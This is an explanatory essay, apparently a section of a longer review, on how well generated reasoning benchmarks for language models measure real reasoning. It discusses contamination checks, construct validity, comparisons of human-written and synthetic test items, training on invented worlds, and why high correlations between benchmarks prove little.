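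If a model has practised one type of problem, a tester can give it larger problems of the same type. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 maths problems with one added clause. It improved slightly on new problems of that length but got worse on problems with two added clauses. In the puzzle-only study, by contrast, training helped with larger grids than the model had practised. Whether practice helps with larger problems therefore has to be tested in each case.

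Larger problems can also reveal which method a model has learned. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) gives models the output of invented functions on strings of letters and asks for an input that would produce it. A model can reason backwards from the output or try possible inputs one by one. Both methods earn the full reward in training, but trying every input should become impractical as the strings get longer. However, larger problems also involve longer texts and replies, so a lower score may have causes other than a poor method.

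Altering a rule can make a puzzle unfamiliar without changing its size. In the second puzzle about Ana and Ben, where Ben says "We are of different kinds", the prompt could state that knights always lie and knaves always tell the truth. The correct answer is then that both are knights, since both statements are false. A model that follows a practised routine may still give the usual answer, that Ana is a knave and Ben is a knight. As with addition in base 9, the altered problem may be harder in itself. A single altered rule also stops being unfamiliar once developers train models on it.

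*Reasoning Core* draws its planning problems from a broader family. Its generator invents the possible actions and their effects for each problem, rather than using one fixed setting such as stacking blocks, so a model can't rely on a routine for one particular puzzle. The model can still get used to the general format, and the 2026 paper doesn't include a reinforcement-learning experiment to show how far such practice carries over.

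### Secret problems, secret generators and disclosure

A generator's random choices depend on a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same problem. A tester can publish the problems from some seeds and keep the rest secret. If a later model does better on the published problems than on the secret ones, it has probably trained on them. This is an easy way to detect training on exact copies, provided there are enough problems to distinguish a real difference from chance. It can't detect training on other problems of the same type, because that raises both scores equally.

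Keeping the whole generator private gives more protection, but a developer may be able to recreate it from a published example or a description of the rules. Liu and colleagues found that hardly any of the existing tests they drew on had a public generator, so they wrote their own versions. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the code for unsolvable problems or shortcuts.

The remaining option is for developers to disclose which problem families they trained on. Liu and colleagues list all 35 of theirs, so readers can see the overlap with BBEH. Such a list would be more useful than a promise that no test problem was in the training data, since the promise could be true even if the model had trained on many problems of the same types. Where developers don't disclose this, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* recommends reporting a second test from the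 same area next to the main one. If a new model improves on the main test but not on the second, the improvement is probably specific to the main test.

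## Whether scores say anything about reasoning on ordinary text

A model could do well on new problems from a family it has never practised and still reason badly about an email or a contract. Whether its score is evidence of how well it reasons about such texts is a question of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the degree to which a score "provides evidence for making claims about the target phenomenon", meaning the ability that the test's users say it measures.

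A generated reasoning test may not measure inference, since a score can also reflect shortcuts, output limits or practice. Even if it does, that inference may not matter outside the test. For example, a problem about wumpuses may measure deduction perfectly, but people rarely have to deduce things from a complete list of rules.

Many tests come with little evidence on either part. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 41% used artificial tasks at least in part, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting.

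### What generated problems leave out

Here is a small piece of everyday reasoning:

> An engineer serviced the boiler in March. Two tenants say their radiators are cold, and a third says hers is fine. Is the boiler broken?

The boiler probably isn't broken, because that would leave all three tenants cold. Closed valves or trapped air are more likely. Reaching this conclusion takes several abilities that the Pim problem doesn't test. The text doesn't say that the tenants share a boiler or that the heating is on, so a reader has to notice the missing premises and decide which to assume. "Fine" could mean hot or just not worth a complaint. The service in March might be slightly relevant, whereas a distractor in a generated problem is irrelevant by design. The tenants' reports support different conclusions, so the reader has to weigh them. Most of the reasoning also depends on background knowledge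 about heating, which generated tests try to make unnecessary.

Some generators include problems whose correct answer is "unknown". But a solver can only score what it can compute, and no solver can compute how much weight to give a tenant's complaint, for example. SynthWorlds' matched worlds don't test this kind of judgement either, because the real and invented versions of a question both leave it out.

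Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Generative evaluation of complex reasoning in large language models* that reasoning in real tasks is intertwined with acquiring and retrieving knowledge, and that their test deliberately separates out the logical part.

### Copies of human-written tests

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) made generated versions of two human-written sets of questions about Wikipedia passages to find out what generated tests lose. CondaQA tests the understanding of negation. In one passage, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could use his guitar afterwards. An edited version lists the guitar among the things destroyed, which reverses the answer. DROP tests reasoning about quantities, such as comparing or subtracting figures in a passage.

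The team had GPT-4-Turbo write new questions and edits, and refined the prompts over several rounds. One author judged that 72.8% of the new CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the new DROP questions followed the original guidelines. Sixteen language-technology researchers compared samples with the human-written versions and mostly said the model's versions followed the guidelines at least as well.

Gill and colleagues then tested five models, using only valid items for which at least two of three people agreed on the answer. The CondaQA columns give the share of questions that a model answered correctly for all four versions of a passage. The DROP columns give F1.

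| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 41.9% | 52.3% | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 37.2% | 47.7% | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 39.5% | 45.5% | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39.5% | 38.6% | 57.9 | 75.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.2% | 36.4% | 50.5 | 74.6 |

On DROP, all five models scored higher on the generated questions than on the human-written ones, and their order by F1 stayed the same. But on CondaQA, Llama fell from first place to last. Gill and colleagues concluded that generated tests can't yet reliably replace human-written ones, even for comparing models.

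The evidence for the change in ranking is fairly weak. The percentages are based on 43 human-written groups of passages and 44 generated ones, so Llama went from 22 correct groups to 16, and chance could explain much of that drop. The ranking may also have changed partly because GPT-4-Turbo wrote the new items. All three OpenAI models did better on them, while the other two models did worse, and Gill and colleagues mention earlier reports that models do unusually well on tasks they wrote themselves.

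The difference in difficulty on DROP may be overstated as well. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on the small human-written sample but 83.1 on 1,000 other questions from the original test, close to its 84.8 on the generated questions. The human-written sample seems to have been unusually hard, and Gill and colleagues couldn't fully explain why.

These findings apply only in part to tests such as PhantomWiki, because a language model wrote the study's copies from real passages and people had to work out the answers. A solver-based generator gives more reliable answers, and its templates don't favour any one company's models. But its items can also follow their specification exactly and still lack the variety of human writing. The human-written CondaQA questions averaged 27 words and the generated ones 18, and templates usually vary their wording even less. The study therefore gives good reason to check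 whether a generated test ranks models as a natural one does, but it doesn't show that solver-based tests rank them wrongly.

### Training on invented worlds

If practice on generated problems improves a model's answers to ordinary questions, the two probably require something in common. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* tested this with PhantomWiki, GSM-Infinite, and two Reasoning Gym generators that produce family-tree problems and knights-and-knaves puzzles. The team trained four models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on 10,000 problems from one generator at a time, with rewards based only on the final answer. They then tested the models on 500 questions from each of five other benchmarks, including HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Each prompt contained the paragraphs needed to answer the question and some irrelevant ones.

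Scores rose on all five tests. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, improved its F1 by 56% to 131% after training on PhantomWiki, though it started low, at 36 on HotpotQA and 14 on MuSiQue. Its scores kept rising as it trained on more problems. The paper attributes the gains to the models learning "knowledge composition", the skill of combining facts over several steps.

The models might instead have learned better habits of reading and answering. A model gains points if it finishes before the length limit, puts its answer where the scoring program looks for it, or replies with a name instead of a whole sentence. To measure part of this, the team trained the same models with a reward for putting an answer, correct or not, in the required tags. This also rewards finishing in time. Here are the HotpotQA scores for three of the models. For the last column, the team trained the two Qwen3 models on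 GSM-Infinite, and the paper gives no exact figure for the third model.

| Model | Before training | Reward for format only | Reward for correct GSM-Infinite answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 38 | 48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59 | 64 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 | 43 | – |

Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct clearly gained a lot from learning the format. Qwen3-0.6B hardly did, so its larger improvement must have another source. The paper draws the same conclusion about Qwen3-1.7B, but the table supports this less strongly, because the format reward alone produced about two thirds of that model's gain. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from anything else.

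The models' written reasoning is further evidence of a shared skill. MuSiQue includes the answer to each intermediate step, such as Belfast in the question about Billy Giles. More of the models' replies contained these intermediate answers as training went on, although the reward never depended on them. This increase could also occur if the models learned to copy more names from the text.

A useful control would be to train a model on questions about invented worlds that each require only one fact. If this helped with real multi-step questions as much as training on invented multi-step questions does, the gains would probably come from careful reading and tidy answers. If it helped much less, learning to combine facts would be the better explanation.

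It is also unclear how far the benefit extends. Two larger models, with 4 and 7 billion weights, improved less consistently, but the team had to train them with poorer settings because it lacked computer memory. Training on real questions worked better than training on generated ones.

Evidence that generated problems are good training material is only indirect evidence that scores on them are informative. In the same paper, the team also trained Qwen3-0.6B to imitate worked solutions to GSM-Infinite problems. Its accuracy on new GSM-Infinite problems rose from 2% to 77%, but its HotpotQA score rose only from 36 to 40. Training with rewards instead raised GSM-Infinite accuracy to 65% and the HotpotQA score to 48. The model trained by imitation therefore did better on the generated problems but worse on the real questions in HotpotQA.

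### Scores that rise together

Builders of generated tests often compare their scores with scores on established tests and report the correlation between the two.

KUMO, a test by Lin, Wang and colleagues, is closer to everyday reasoning than most because models have to decide what evidence to collect. In a medical version, the model receives lists of possible diseases and medical tests, and a guidebook that explains which results rule out which diseases. It orders one test at a time, reads the result and tries to identify the disease with as few tests as possible. A solver keeps the results consistent, and a language model writes the guidebook. Hard problems have 12 possible diseases and 16 tests.

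Lin and colleagues ran 23 models on KUMO and compared their scores with those on three established tests. Some correlations exceeded 0.9. Correlations were higher for KUMO's hard problems than for its easy ones, and higher with MMLU-Pro (exam questions from many subjects) and LiveBench's reasoning section than with LongBench V2, which tests understanding of long texts. The team took the correlations as evidence that KUMO is relevant to real-world applications.

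TMBench, which Wu, Han and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models*, is much further from ordinary text. A model has to apply rules to a string of symbols. At each step it reads the first symbol, adds that symbol's replacement to the end of the string, and deletes the first two symbols. Suppose A adds BC, B adds A, and C adds AAA. Starting from AAB, the string changes like this:

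| Step | First symbol | After adding | After deleting two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | AABBC | BBC |
| 2 | B | BBCA | CA |
| 3 | C | CAAAA | AAA |

The task requires no outside knowledge and hardly any language, but across 12 models, the share of problems a model completed without error correlated at 0.882 with its average score on two mathematics tests and one science test. The correlation with MMLU-Pro was weaker. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate. If they were a random sample, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.62 to 0.97, and the estimate is even less certain because some of the models are related and come from the same company.

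*Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (2025) reports that scores on its generated problems about data structures correlate strongly with scores on several tests of practical work, including programming tasks and questions about tables.

### Why a high correlation proves little

Scores on two tests can correlate strongly because the tests measure the same ability, or because some models are better at nearly everything. Psychologists therefore check that scores correlate with those on tests of related abilities (convergent validity), and much less with those on tests of unrelated ones (discriminant validity). *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that researchers should start from a theory of which abilities are related. For example, the theory might predict that reasoning scores correlate with working memory but not with social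 intelligence.

Language models rarely show the second pattern. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations with scores on all of 12 benchmarks, covering academic knowledge, coding, long texts, instruction following and professional work. The rank correlation, which compares how two benchmarks order the models, was positive for every pair and averaged 0.79. A correlation of 0.8 between a generated test and a natural one is therefore about what one would expect between any two of these benchmarks.

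*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) attributes much of the correlation between tasks to model size, since larger models tend to do better at everything. According to Zhu, adjusting for size in Kearns's data lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. Developers often don't publish the sizes of leading models, so Zhu used release dates instead, which explained about half of the variation in the main factor behind the scores.

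A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose two tests each have a correlation of 0.9 with a model's general strength and nothing else in common. Their correlation with each other is then

0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

If the observed correlation is 0.88, the correlation that remains after removing general strength is

(0.88 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.37.

The 0.9 is only an assumption, but it shows that an impressive correlation can leave a modest link between the particular abilities in question.

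In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied 53 models and 56 benchmarks and found that reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks on model rankings about as closely as they agreed with one another. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, using the same score format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as testing the same concept. The clearest divide was between tests that use a language model as judge and tests that don't. A generated test may therefore agree with a maths test partly because both require one short, exact answer.

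KUMO's strong correlation with MMLU-Pro is puzzling, because KUMO supplies the knowledge each task needs so that it can measure reasoning separately, while MMLU-Pro depends heavily on what a model already knows. The correlation suggests that much of the agreement comes from models' general strength. TMBench's weaker correlation with MMLU-Pro is a better sign, because it is closer to what one would expect from a test of rule-following.

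High correlations support using a cheap generated test to roughly rank a wide range of models. They don't show that the test measures the reasoning used in the natural task, and they are little help in choosing between two models of similar strength.

A stricter check would be to predict models' scores on a natural task from their general strength, then see whether adding their scores on the generated test improves the prediction. Zhu did something similar by predicting scores on each of twelve benchmarks from scores on the other eleven. Predictions based on three factors were slightly better than those based on one, which suggests that the benchmarks measure more than general strength. This advantage held with linear prediction methods but reversed with methods based on decision trees, so it isn't reliable.

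### The case for a narrow test

Some defenders of generated tests don't accept that a test should resemble daily use. Reading an optician's chart doesn't resemble driving, but a person who can't read the large letters shouldn't drive. *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* argues along these lines that real-world benchmarks mix structural reasoning with retrieving knowledge, following instructions and understanding language, so when a model fails on one, it is hard to tell which ability it lacks.

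*L0-Reasoning Bench* (2025) makes a similar case for a test in which models carry out simple programs step by step. It presents the test as a check on precise rule-following that complements broader tests. It leaves the relationship with real-world tasks to future work, partly because there are too few suitable tasks for comparison. Even Gill and colleagues recommend generated problems as cheap "unit tests" (a programmer's term for small checks of single functions), alongside human-written tests of harder and more varied cases.

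Low scores are better evidence about reasoning on ordinary text than high scores are. If a model loses track of who has which object in a short, unambiguous story, there is good reason to doubt it on an insurance claim that requires the same tracking and much else. A high score removes that doubt, but the model could still fail on the claim, which may also be vague, incomplete or misleading.

Low scores can mislead too, because the test removes help that a model may have in ordinary work. The model may do better on familiar topics, as text-davinci-002 did with real animal categories, or it may be able to run code. Anyone who treats a low score on a narrow test as a warning about a real task therefore has to show that the task depends on the same ability and that the model will have no other way to do it.

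*Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that a high score is meaningful only if there is reason to think it predicts performance on related real-world tasks, and that there rarely is. This is a strong objection to using a puzzle score to forecast how useful a model will be, but a weaker one to using the puzzle to find out why a model fails.

What a score shows about reasoning on ordinary text depends largely on how broad a claim the tester makes. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths, but want more clarity when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning. Similarly, a PhantomWiki score can support a claim about how well a model connects stated facts about people. To support a claim about how well it reasons about contracts, a tester would need results on contracts, including some with vague terms and missing clauses.
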